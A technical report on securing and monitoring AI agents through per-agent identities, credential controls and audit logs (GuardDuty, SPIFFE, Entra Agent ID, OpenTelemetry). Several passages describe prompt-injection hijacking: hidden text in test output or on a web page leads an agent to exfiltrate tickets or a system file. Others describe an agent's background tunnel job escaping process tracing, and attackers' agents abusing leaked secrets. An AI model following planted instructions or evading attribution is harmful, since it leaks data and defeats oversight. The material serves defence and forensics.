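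An intruder could avoid the original rule by renting a server at AWS and using the credentials from there. AWS (2022) closed this gap with a second rule, which raises an alert when the credentials are used from an address in a different AWS customer account from the original server's. The second rule doesn't cover an intruder who uses the credentials from another machine in the same account or from the original server itself.

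The alert can also have harmless causes, which AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes. Authorised staff sometimes export a server's credentials for use elsewhere, though AWS discourages it. Some companies route their cloud traffic out through their own data centre, so every request appears to come from outside AWS. AWS suggests suppressing the alert for that one range of addresses, but an intruder behind the same gateway would then go unnoticed.

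When another AWS account appears in the alert, AWS tells the investigator to check whether that account is connected to the company, then ask the owner of the credentials whether they recognise it. If they don't, the investigator should treat the credentials as stolen. This procedure depends on the credentials having an owner who can be asked.

If the same outside machine keeps using the credentials, GuardDuty's model learns to classify this as expected and stops raising the alert for that machine, though it re-evaluates this as behaviour changes. This spares analysts repeated alerts about a harmless arrangement. But if nobody investigates the first alert, an intruder who keeps using the credentials can also end up classified as expected.

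AWS has since extended the approach to containers and short-lived cloud functions, where an agent might plausibly run. The rule for credentials used outside AWS covers both, but the rule for credentials used from another AWS account covers only containers.

### What carries over to agents

Each of these detections relies on a credential that belongs to one workload. Salesloft could call any other address suspect because the tokens belonged only to Drift, and GuardDuty can do the same because each server has its own credentials. An agent that uses an employee's account removes this advantage, since the employee may legitimately use it from several places. NIST therefore recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

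Some identity systems already offer this. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that in Entra, Microsoft's directory service, an agent's sign-ins appear in the same format as those of other applications, so a company can reuse its existing monitoring. However, each agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint, and anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can take over every agent made from it. If an outside supplier publishes the blueprint, the supplier holds the credential and the customer can neither see nor replace it. Drift's customers were in a similar position in 2025. Datadog advises companies to create the blueprint in their own directory where they can.

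#### Origin and lifetime

Restrictions on where requests can come from work for agents as they do for other software, provided the agent runs somewhere fixed. The order in which an agent calls its tools doesn't affect where its requests come from. These restrictions are harder to apply to a coding agent on a laptop that moves between home, office and train. A company can instead tie the agent's token to a cryptographic key. With an OAuth extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program signs each request with a private key, and the service refuses the token if the signature is missing or wrong, so a thief needs the key as well as the token.

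Neither restriction helps against a hijacked agent, which passes every check of origin because it runs on the right machine with its own token and key. The same is true if an intruder controls the machine itself. Checks of origin can therefore reveal that a credential is being used away from its owner, but not that it is being misused on the owner's own machine.

Short credential lifetimes also carry over to agents, but the Drift case shows their limits. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for all its third-party connections every week. The intruder exported the cases about four and a half days after first signing in, so if Cloudflare had already been replacing the Drift credential weekly, a replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling within that period. Even then, it would have helped only if the intruder could not fetch the new credential from Drift. The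 export took less than four minutes, so an intruder who moved faster could have finished within the lifetime of almost any credential.

Expiry therefore works best against intruders who come back repeatedly, as this one did on five different days, and against old keys left in files. It has to cover refresh tokens too, because a thief who holds one can keep obtaining new access tokens. Expiry is easier in one respect for agents that exist for a single task, because their credentials can expire when the task ends.

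#### Owners

An agent needs a named owner as much as a server does, but its owner can answer fewer questions. Someone who runs a backup server knows whether another account should be using its credentials. Someone who asked an agent to find out why a test fails can confirm the request, the time and the machine, but may not know why the agent read a particular configuration file. The analyst should ask the owner what the task was and compare the answer with the log, because a busy owner who is asked "was this you?" may just say yes.

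#### First use of something new

A backup job that reads four databases should not open a fifth, so an attempt to do so deserves an alert. Applied to agents, this rule produces more false alarms because, as NIST warns, they may use tools and data that nobody expected them to use. An agent may open a new file or table only because today's task is different.

The rule remains more useful for changes in an agent's permissions. Obtaining a new role, adding a password to an application or approving another application gives an agent more permissions, whereas reading a new table only uses those it already has. Few ordinary tasks require additional permissions, and the intruders in Microsoft's network had to acquire them before they could read any mail.

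Alerts on new access grants also cover attacks that origin checks miss. Microsoft (2026) describes campaigns from mid-2025 in which intruders phoned employees, pretended to be IT support and talked them into approving an application that the intruders controlled. In several cases they disguised it as Data Loader, a legitimate Salesforce tool. The intruders did not steal an existing token and move it, so there was no usual origin to compare against. Kaleli and colleagues recommend letting only administrators approve applications, which also gives the company a natural place to record an agent's owner and purpose.

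#### Fixed calls and volumes

Lists of expected calls lose the most usefulness when applied to agents, because agents vary their calls even between runs of the same task, as Yagubyan found. A list that allows only the calls an agent made last week will raise an alert when the agent solves the same problem with different calls.

Cloudflare's timeline shows why a looser list would not help much. The intruder listed the types of record, looked up the structure of one of them, counted the entries, checked the request limits and ran a bulk export. This is very odd behaviour for a chat tool on a website, but an agent asked to analyse a year of support cases might sensibly take the same steps in the same order, and might even delete the finished job to tidy up. The calls alone couldn't distinguish the intruder from such an agent, but the address or a record of the task could.

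Fixed limits on volume become less effective in the same way. After the Gainsight theft, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members to look for bulk exports of contacts, accounts and cases. That is good advice for an integration that normally fetches one customer at a time, but an agent may fetch one record in the morning and 50,000 in the afternoon because two people asked it for different things. A limit high enough to allow the afternoon's export would miss most thefts in the morning.

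A company can respond by limiting an agent's permissions instead of prescribing its path. An agent that answers customers' questions may need to read single cases in an unpredictable order, but it doesn't need to export them in bulk, and Salesforce or any other service can refuse a bulk export request without checking whether it is unusual. Tight permissions can also block an intruder's actions. In an attack on cloud customers that Microsoft (2026) investigated, the intruder tried to add credentials to an application's identity to keep access after losing the stolen user accounts, but lacked permission. The intruder then continued the attack by taking over three more user accounts.

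For a fixed workload, a refusal of this kind is also a useful alarm, because a backup job that has worked for a year should never request access it isn't allowed. Agents, though, run into refusals during legitimate work and try something else. NIST adds that an agent with strictly limited rights may still find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more, so a company that puts agents on its network also has to clear out its old service accounts.

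Intruders now use agents to look for such credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes intruders who used ARTEX, an attack framework built on AI agents, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. The intruders' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. If the stolen identity belongs to a nightly synchronisation job, a simple list of expected calls will catch the intruder's agent, because its exploring and retrying will look nothing like the job's usual work. The list won't catch it as easily if the identity belongs to one of the company's own agents, which also explore and retry.

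## Giving each agent its own identity and checking what runs behind it

A service can tell that the wrong person or agent is using a credential only if it knows who should be using it. Many agents have no credential of their own and sign in as the employee who started them, so the resulting records don't show which of the two acted.

### When an agent signs in as its user

Suppose Alice, a developer, asks a coding agent on her laptop to find out why a payments test fails, and the agent uses her saved tokens. At 10:02 the company's ticket system receives a request for 40 customer tickets and logs the time, Alice's account and her laptop's address. Alice may have opened the tickets herself, the agent may have fetched them for the test, or an intruder who controls her laptop may have sent the request. The log entry is the same in each case because all three use the same token from the same laptop.

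The laptop's endpoint records may show that a shell under the agent made the connection. But if the ticket system belongs to an outside supplier, an analyst has to match two companies' logs by time, which works badly when Alice and her agent are using the system at the same time.

In its post on agent identity, NIST calls this credential sharing, which security staff have told people to avoid since passwords began. The main objection is about accountability. Making payments and sharing health records require non-repudiation, meaning that a company can prove who acted and that person can't credibly deny it. If Alice denies opening the tickets, the company can't tell from the log whether she is telling the truth.

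NIST also warns against static API keys, the fixed strings that many online services accept from programs. These keys usually give access to everything the service offers, so a company can't restrict an agent to part of it. Modern tokens don't automatically fix this, because the roles behind them may be just as broad.

Asking a person to approve each step offers limited protection. Intruders who have a password sometimes send the victim sign-in prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. A user whose agent asks permission all day learns the same habit of approving requests to make them stop. The Model Context Protocol also has a feature, called elicitation, that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then sign in as the user instead of under its own identity, so the protocol's specification warns against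 requesting sensitive information this way.

Giving the agent a separate account with a static key solves only part of the problem, because requests from anyone who has copied the key are also logged under the agent's name.

### How a program gets an identity it can prove

In security engineering, a workload is a running program that does a job. Somebody has to store a workload's first secret where the program can read it, and an intruder may be able to read it there too. Workload identity systems avoid this problem through attestation, which means examining the program and its machine before issuing a credential.

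SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE consists of a central server and a small local service on every machine. An identifier for the agent in the example could look like this:

`spiffe://acme.example/ns/payments/sa/test-runner`

The first part, acme.example, is the trust domain, the group of systems that rely on the same signing authority. The rest shows that the agent belongs to the "payments" area and runs under the service account "test-runner". It follows a pattern that Istio uses on Kubernetes. Istio manages connections between services, and Kubernetes runs programs across a group of machines.

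SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a workload obtains its credential:

1. An administrator registers the workload on the server. The entry pairs the identifier with properties the process must have, such as a user ID, a file path or a Kubernetes service account.
2. The local service proves which machine it is on. On an AWS virtual server it sends an identity document supplied by AWS, and the SPIRE server asks AWS whether the document is valid. Elsewhere it might use a key in a security chip or a join token that works only once.
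3. The server gives the local service its own identity and sends it the registration entries for that machine.
4. The local service asks the server to sign credentials for those entries and keeps them ready.
5. The agent's process asks the local service for an identity, without sending a password. The local service asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties.
6. If the properties match an entry, the local service hands over the credential.

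The credential is typically a certificate that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When the agent connects to the ticket system, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless without that key. The certificate is short-lived, and the local service automatically fetches a replacement before it expires.

SPIRE's server checks the machine but leaves checking the process to the local service. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine could therefore start a program with the expected user ID and path and collect the agent's credential. The intruder couldn't collect credentials for agents registered on other machines, because the server sends each machine only its own entries. Still, the risk of theft is a good reason to keep a powerful agent off a machine that many people administer.

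The properties also have to be specific enough to distinguish the agent from other programs. If the entry requires only a user ID, every program running under that ID qualifies, including any shell the agent opens. Adding a file path doesn't help much with a homemade Python agent, because the path is that of the Python interpreter, which is the same for any other script it runs.

If ten copies of the agent run under the test-runner account, they all have the same identifier, so the ticket system's log can't show which copy asked for the tickets. Giving each copy its own service account would fix this, but somebody has to create and register those accounts.

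### Rules for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on how to apply these systems to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes a set of practices built almost entirely from existing standards. Its six authors work at security and technology companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft, and a group document named draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by September 2026. This section describes the rules in the July version, which the group may still change.

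The draft treats agents as workloads. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity, so investigators can follow it from one system's log to another's. Its credentials must expire and be tied cryptographically to the identifier. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they convey no identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

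The system that issues credentials should check the agent and the environment it runs in when it first issues a credential and at every renewal. The result can affect the credential's terms as well as whether the agent gets one. For example, an agent on a machine with overdue updates might get a credential that lasts ten minutes instead of an hour.

Another rule is that the language model must not have access to credentials. If the surrounding program adds the credential after the model has written an action such as "fetch ticket 4711", text hidden in a ticket can't trick the model into revealing it. Yaron Sheffer, who reviewed the draft in June, asked for this rule because the model is the part most vulnerable to prompt injection. Bu (2026), in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, suggests that the component holding the credential should also check each request against a policy and refuse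 those that break it.

The rule is hard to follow with coding agents, because a model that can run shell commands can read any file its account can read, including saved tokens. The credential therefore has to be stored outside that account, in a separate service that makes the authorised requests for the agent.

*Assembly Required* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data storage company, already let customers' programs connect with workload credentials instead of a static key. Lombardo, who wrote it and co-wrote the draft, argues that the standards exist and that companies mainly lack a description of how those standards fit together.

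Other specialists doubt the fit is so good. According to the minutes of a July IETF meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft because it conflated definitions, and another questioned whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret counts as a workload. Sheffer's review raises a more practical problem. The model suits software that a company builds and runs itself, but a company that buys or rents an agent may be unable to examine it or control its identity.

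Sheffer also noted that the draft covered issuing and renewing credentials but not retiring them. The July version still describes only those two phases. Retirement matters because investigators may need to find out months later which agent an identifier belonged to, and reusing it for a new agent would make the old logs misleading.

Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting that when an agent starts other agents, these sub-agents often act with the first agent's credentials, so all the requests appear to the receiving service to come from the first agent. Tying the credential to a key doesn't necessarily prevent this, because sub-agents inside the same process can use the same key.

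NIST is working on the same questions but has not yet produced a design that companies can follow. Booth and colleagues published NIST's concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that they asked whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, and how companies should issue and revoke its credentials.

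In November, the project's status was still "Soliciting Comments". NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The page now uses "SI" (super intelligence) for AI. NIST now takes feedback continuously and has not decided whether to build a demonstration or publish something else.

### Tokens that name both the agent and the user

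The test-runner identifier shows which program made a request but not whom the program was working for. With delegation, a person or system gives the agent limited authority, and the record identifies both parties.

Under the IETF draft, Alice gives the agent delegated access through OAuth. The agent sends her browser to the company's authorisation server, where she signs in and approves the access, so the agent never handles her password. The server returns a code to the agent, which proves its own identity with its workload credential and exchanges the code for an access token.

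A token for the payments test might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | test-runner | The agent that obtained the token |
| sub | alice | The person it acts for |
| aud | ticket-system | The service that should accept it |
| scope | tickets.read | What the agent may do there |
| exp | 10:15 | When the token expires |

The ticket system can now record that test-runner made the 10:02 request for Alice. If Alice opens the tickets in her browser, the client_id belongs to the ticket system's own web page. An agent that doesn't act for a particular user, such as one that checks backups at night, gets a token in its own name only.

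This helps only if the services read the right fields. Some related proposals put the agent in a separate field called act, short for actor. Lombardo describes one for transaction tokens, which accompany a request from one internal service to the next. A company that receives both kinds of token has to look for agents in both places.

A large service may pass a request through several smaller programs, and an access token that travels with it can end up in a log or crash report. Whoever finds the token could use it for a different request, such as a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which is valid only for the original transaction with its original details.

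Some requests may need Alice's explicit approval. Under the draft, a click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the authorisation server must make the final decision. The server could, for example, send a prompt to her phone. This guards against a hijacked agent reporting a click that never happened. The prompts have to be rare, though, or Alice will approve them without reading them.

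### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is an example of how a large directory service handles agents. Copilot Studio and Foundry, Microsoft's tools for building agents, already use it. Unlike SPIRE, it gives individual agents no credentials of their own, which matters a great deal after a theft.

The credential belongs to the blueprint, the template from which the agents are made. According to Datadog Security Labs, the service that runs the agents presents the blueprint's credential and names the agent it will act as. Entra returns a token, which the service exchanges for a second token in that agent's name. A log entry under that name therefore shows that someone with the blueprint's credential chose that agent.

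A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (one organisation's separate directory), while an ordinary Entra application has one. Each agent identity can also have a user account, which lets it have a mailbox or join a Teams channel. If a blueprint is used in three tenants, a single stolen credential could expose 750 agents and as many user accounts.

Intruders sometimes take over an ordinary application by adding a new credential to its identity in the victim's tenant. This arrangement prevents them from doing that to an individual Entra agent, so defenders have fewer places to watch for new credentials.

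How much a thief gains depends on the agents' permissions. Microsoft prevents agents from holding the most powerful role, Global Administrator, but an agent can still be an Exchange administrator and control the company's mail system. A blueprint can also pass permissions to its agents. Entra adds these when it issues a token and doesn't show them on the agents' entries, so an analyst who looks only at an agent's entry may underestimate what it can do.

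A company can limit this by naming each inherited permission. The alternative setting passes on every permission the blueprint has for a given service, including any that an administrator adds later. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list.

Microsoft also expects each agent to have a human sponsor who is responsible for its purpose. If the sponsor leaves the company, Entra assigns the agent to the sponsor's manager so that it still has an owner, though the manager may not know anything about the agent.

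If an administrator suspects an agent, they can disable that agent alone, disable its blueprint or block every agent in the tenant. If an intruder has the blueprint's credential, disabling one agent achieves little because the intruder can still use the blueprint's other agents. Disabling the blueprint stops them all, including those doing legitimate work. If a company gives its most privileged agents separate blueprints, a stolen credential exposes fewer agents and disabling a blueprint interrupts fewer.

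Blocking every agent relies on Conditional Access, Entra's rules for who may sign in. These rules apply when an agent requests a token, but not when a blueprint requests one to create more agents. Microsoft warns that a complete block could also push teams back to ordinary application accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents.

### What attestation proves

Suppose the failing test's output contains hidden instructions for test-runner to fetch every customer ticket and send the contents to an outside address, and the agent follows them. As with checks of origin, every identity check still succeeds, and the token correctly names both test-runner and Alice.

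Attestation establishes which software holds the key. The hidden text didn't change that software, so better evidence about the software wouldn't reveal the attack. A company could check a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and its instruction files before issuing a credential. This would catch an intruder who had altered those files, but not one whose instructions arrive in a web page or test result an hour later. Sheffer suggested attaching fresh evidence to individual messages, which would reveal software changes sooner but still wouldn't cover what the model reads.

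The company may also be unable to check the model itself, because many agents send their text to a model at an outside provider. Evidence from the company's machine doesn't show which instructions that model will follow.

It might seem that identity contributes little to telling legitimate agents from intruders, since the hijacked agent passes. But the check has a different effect on each of the five actors:

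| Actor | Result when services require a key-bound agent credential |
|---|---|
| Sanctioned agent | Passes |
| Unsanctioned agent | Gets no agent credential, but may still use the employee's account |
| Hijacked agent | Passes |
| Intruder with a copied credential | Fails without the private key |
| Intruder's own agent | Fails unless it can obtain or use a registered agent's key |

Before the change, an alert on Alice's account could have come from Alice, any program on her laptop or anyone who had copied her token. An entry made with test-runner's key must have come from test-runner or from somebody who controls either its machine or the system that issues its credentials. An analyst can then concentrate on whether fetching the tickets was part of the task and whether the machine shows signs of a break-in.

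Identity can also limit what a hijacked agent does. If test-runner's token only allows it to read tickets, hidden text can make it leak them but can't make it approve a payment through that token. Bu similarly argues that the component holding the credential can still reject a forbidden request after prompt injection has compromised the model.

These benefits disappear if the ticket system still accepts Alice's token from any program, because an unsanctioned agent or an intruder can then use the token and look like Alice. A log entry without an agent's name therefore isn't evidence that a person did the work. The company could require agent credentials on the interfaces meant for programs and accept employee sessions only on the website, although an agent that controls a browser could still use the website.

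### Laptops, company clouds and rented agents

How well attestation works depends heavily on where the agent runs. In the company's own cloud, an agent can have a virtual server or container to itself, with a service account that no other program uses. The cloud provider can confirm the server's identity, and special hardware can protect the key. The evidence then identifies one program with little ambiguity.

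On a laptop, the agent usually runs under the employee's account, so it has the same user ID as the browser, the editor and any malicious program the employee has opened. NIST says that agents on laptops are also hard to keep in a central identity register.

Device management software, which companies use to control employees' laptops, can supply some of the missing evidence by confirming that a laptop belongs to the company and has its security settings in place. The IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) minutes record that the IETF draft's writers proposed this for employees' machines at a June meeting. This evidence describes only the machine, so Alice's agent and an intruder's program on her laptop would share it.

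NIST expects people to keep running agents locally and suggests confining them, for example in a tightly controlled container. A container can give the agent its own account and files, so an identity service can distinguish it from the employee's other programs. But a container can also hide the agent from endpoint tools, as Windows' Linux environment did in Canale and Soulis's tests. A company that uses containers for identity therefore also has to collect records from inside them.

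Agents on an outside supplier's platform present a different problem because the customer can't inspect the machine they run on. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes how employees create agents whenever a new channel or project needs one, but usually lack the right to issue credentials for the services those agents use. As a result, all the agents tend to end up sharing one credential, and the services can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

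Carleton, an Anthropic employee, proposes in a personal, exploratory draft that the platform vouch for each agent. An administrator configures a service once to trust the platform's signature for that customer. Whenever the agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing the agent's permanent identifier, valid for five minutes in Carleton's example, and the service's authorisation server exchanges it for an access token. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing for it, and access ends when the last statement and token have expired.

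New agents need no registration under this scheme, so the authorisation server has to accept identifiers it has not received before. That suits employees who create agents every day, but an intruder who takes over an employee's account on the platform could also create an agent with a valid identity. The platform would correctly confirm to the service that the agent was genuine. To find the intruder, the customer would need the platform's records of who created the agent and when.

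## Recording actions so that they can be traced to an agent

A token that names both test-runner and Alice shows who asked for access, but not what the agent did with that access or why. To find out, an investigator needs a record of each action that shows whether an agent took it, whether the agent belongs to the company, and whether the action was part of the agent's assigned work.

### What an entry has to contain

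Suppose test-runner is still looking for the cause of the failing payments test and downloads a list of failed payments from the company's cloud storage. A complete entry for this file read could look like this:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:06:31.204 UTC | Matching with other logs |
| Agent identifier | spiffe://acme.example/ns/payments/sa/test-runner | Looking the agent up in the inventory |
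| Agent software version | 2.4.1 | Checking whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Model version | example-model-2026-09-30 | The same, for the model |
| User acted for | alice | Finding the person to ask |
| Task number | PAY-812 | Finding out what Alice asked for |
| Session number | 7f3c | Collecting the other steps of this run |
| Tool called | storage.read_file | Seeing how the agent acted |
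| Target | acme-payments/failed/latest.csv | Seeing what it touched |
| Outcome | Success, 48,210 bytes, storage request 9K2D | Finding the same read in the cloud log |
| Machine and process | build-14, process 8841, started 10:00:12 | Finding the program in the endpoint log |
| Material just read | Output of test run 3317: link to a saved copy, and its fingerprint | Looking for hidden instructions |

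Ordinary logs contain about half of these fields. They usually omit the task number and the material the agent had just read, and without them an investigator can't tell whether the agent was doing its job. The agent might have fetched the list of failed payments because Alice's request called for it, or because it followed an instruction in the test output.

The fingerprint is a number computed from the text, so if anybody alters the saved copy, the two will no longer match. The record should link to the last item the agent read, and the session number should lead to all the earlier material, because what the agent reads usually stays in the model's context for much of the session, and an instruction it read at 10:01 can take effect at 10:06.

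### Following one read through four logs

An investigation might start with an alert from the cloud provider about an unusual download. The investigator could then proceed as follows:

1. The cloud log shows that test-runner's identity read the file at 10:06:31 from the address of build-14, under request number 9K2D. It contains nothing about Alice or the task.
2. The request number leads to the agent's own entry, which supplies Alice's name, the task and the session.
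3. The identity log shows that the authorisation server issued test-runner a token for Alice at 10:00, after she signed in from her usual laptop.
4. The endpoint log for build-14 shows which program process 8841 was, what started it, and whether it connected anywhere unfamiliar after the download.
5. The saved test output shows what the agent had read before it acted.

If the output contains an instruction to fetch the failed payments and send them to an outside address, the agent was probably hijacked. If it contains only an error message about failed payments, the download looks like ordinary debugging.

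A read that appears in the cloud log but not in the agent or endpoint logs suggests that someone used the credential from another machine. The source address in the cloud log can confirm this.

A company has to set up its logs before it needs to trace an action to an agent. AWS, for example, doesn't log reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns this on. Records of the same action in different logs also need a shared ID. Timestamps aren't enough to match them, because an agent can make several calls within a second and clocks on different machines may disagree by more than that. The logs also need to record a process's start time along with its ID, since operating systems reuse process IDs.

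### OpenTelemetry's conventions

If every agent used its own field names, an analyst would have to write a separate search for each. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records programs make of their own operations. One type of record, called a span, describes a single operation, such as a call to a model, and all spans from the same job share a trace ID. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) dates the project's work on language models to April 2024. That work has since expanded to agents and their tools.

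OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, the conversation and the data source. Each tool call gets its own span, which contains the tool's name. The call's arguments and results, which would include the path of Alice's file, appear only where privacy policies permit.

The agent conventions have no field that identifies the user an agent acts for. Developers can add one, but they may give it different names.

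Traces can also break where an agent calls an MCP server. The agent and the server produce separate traces, and nothing connects them unless both pass on the trace ID. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe how to do this, but a company can't make an outside supplier's server follow them.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* announces that the project moved them to a separate repository. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the move happened in June 2026, and that the new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release by 21 August.

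Renaming a field can silently break a detection search. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry semantic conventions renamed the field for the model provider and replaced the separate events for each message with three combined fields. Existing tools keep producing the format of version 1.36 or older unless somebody switches them over, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same thing. A search that uses only the new name will miss records from an agent that still uses the old one.

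### Formats for security events

OpenTelemetry mainly serves developers who want to see why a program runs slowly or gives wrong results. Security teams have the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events that lets an analyst search records from different products under the same field names. AWS and Splunk announced OCSF in 2022, according to a guest post in VentureBeat.

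OCSF's version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a set of fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a reference page generated from the schema, lists only two fields, one for the model and one for the exchange of messages, including the session. Neither is dedicated to an agent's identity.

The AI fields apply to events about API calls, data stores and processes. The record of test-runner's download can include them because the download was an API call. If the agent had opened the same list on a local disk, OCSF would class the event as file activity, and the AI fields don't apply to file activity. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* gives its source as development version 1.9.0, so the next release may well have the same limit.

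OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, offers a workaround in its agent observability standard, which is to record an agent's request as an API call and put the agent in the user field, with the type "AI Agent". An analyst can then find the agent, but a company that does this needs somewhere else to record the human user.

Microsoft's documentation for Sentinel, its SIEM, describes a separate format for agent events, with fields for the agent, its blueprint, the user, the model, the tool, the session and the result. The format is at version 0.1.0 and requires none of these fields. The mandatory fields record details such as the time and the product that reported the event, so an entry can be valid without naming any agent.

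| What the investigator needs | OpenTelemetry agent and tool spans | OCSF with its AI fields | Sentinel agent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Yes | No dedicated field | Yes |
| Agent software version | Yes | No dedicated field | No |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User acted for | No | Yes, unless the agent takes that field | Yes |
| Task number | No | No dedicated field | No |
| Session number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
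| Tool called | Yes | As an API operation | Yes |
| Target | Only in the tool's arguments | Yes | No field for a file |
| Outcome | Errors; full results if permitted | Yes | Yes |
| Material just read | In the chat history, if someone switches recording on | No | No dedicated field |

None of the three has a dedicated field for the task number. A session number can't replace it, because it identifies a run of the agent and not the request that justified the run. A company therefore has to define this field itself and make sure its agents fill it in.

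### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to make a system's operation traceable, so that its provider and the organisations using it can notice risks.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants normally would, while a coding agent normally would not.

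The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, says the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.

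Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Another high-risk system, such as a hiring agent, might therefore satisfy the article with a log that omits which tool it called or what it had just read.

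### How Microsoft Entra records agents

An agent with its own identity can still be hard to find in a log. Microsoft's FAQ for Entra Agent ID states that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. An agent's actions under its own identity appear as those of a service principal, Entra's name for an application's identity in one tenant. If the agent uses its own user account, its actions look like an employee's. The investigator has to copy the object's identifier from the log and look up the object's type separately. That lookup may fail if somebody has since deleted the agent.

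Microsoft's documentation on agent logs contradicts the FAQ. The documentation describes an agentType field in audit events, where any value other than notAgentic means that an agent was involved. A second field, blueprintId, identifies the agent's blueprint.

The newer arrangement is very probably current. The documentation lists the changes to the log format one by one, and Microsoft's later edition for its Chinese cloud still includes the field. The FAQ's answer seems to predate the change.

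Old searches can still overlook agents because the names of the activities haven't changed. Creating an agent identity still appears as "Add service principal", as it does for any other application. Programs that fetch the logs through Microsoft Graph, the company's programming interface, must add a special header to the request to receive two of the agent values, including the one for agents' user accounts. Searching for everything except notAgentic is safer than searching for each agent type by name.

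Graph's activity logs, which record requests to the Graph interface itself, still appear not to identify agents as such. According to the FAQ, they list agents as applications or users, so an investigator must join them with the sign-in logs to tell which are agents. The sign-in logs have filters for agents, but an agent's sign-ins may be spread over all four of Entra's sign-in log types because it can act for a user or in its own name.

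The agentType field describes the account, not the program using it. If Alice's coding agent works under her account, Entra marks both her actions and the agent's as notAgentic.

### Tracing an action through its parent processes

When an agent has no identity of its own and keeps no usable log, an investigator can work backwards through the process lineage in the endpoint records. For example, Claude Code may have started a shell that ran curl, a data transfer tool, to upload a file. Tracing curl back through the shell to Claude Code ties the upload to the agent without relying on anything the agent reported.

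The chain of parent processes breaks when the agent gets some other program to do the work. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, shells running under Claude Code installed a background job to keep a tunnel open. The operating system starts such jobs, so the chain doesn't link the job's later actions to Claude Code. To trace them to the agent, the investigator has to find when the job was installed.

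Agents that operate ordinary applications cause the same problem. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) considers Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can open Word and edit a document on the user's behalf. The endpoint record then names Word as the program that changed the file. Microsoft Defender has no field to show whether an AI directed the edit, so the consultancy estimates this with a score from 0 to 100.

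An action scores 90 to 100 if the agent's own program performed it, and 80 to 100 if that program contacted an AI provider or Microsoft 365 directly. If another program, such as Word or Chrome, acted on a file the agent had recently touched in the same user session, the action scores 50 to 79, and the consultancy calls it "AI-mediated". Actions that score 30 to 49 need human review, and the method suppresses anything lower as background activity.

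Security Risk Advisors calls the method probabilistic and a starting point for tuning, and gives no error rates. The middle band is easy to get wrong. If Cowork reads a contract and Alice edits it by hand a minute later, her edit matches every condition for an AI-mediated action. The top band partly depends on the name claude.exe, which an intruder can give to any program, so the investigator should also check the file's signature.

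Even a correct score shows only that an agent acted. Hidden text in the contract could have prompted Cowork's edit, and the score would be the same.

### Matching system activity to what the model wrote

To learn why an agent acted, an investigator needs the text that passed between the agent and its model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects this text and the agent's actions at the same time, without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

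The tool AgentSight attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic and copies the model's messages while they are unencrypted. It also records when the agent or its descendant processes start programs, open files or make connections. It then links actions to messages by following process lineage, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and checking whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action.

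Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an attack. They told a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read a system file that lists user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model then analyzed the merged record and classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

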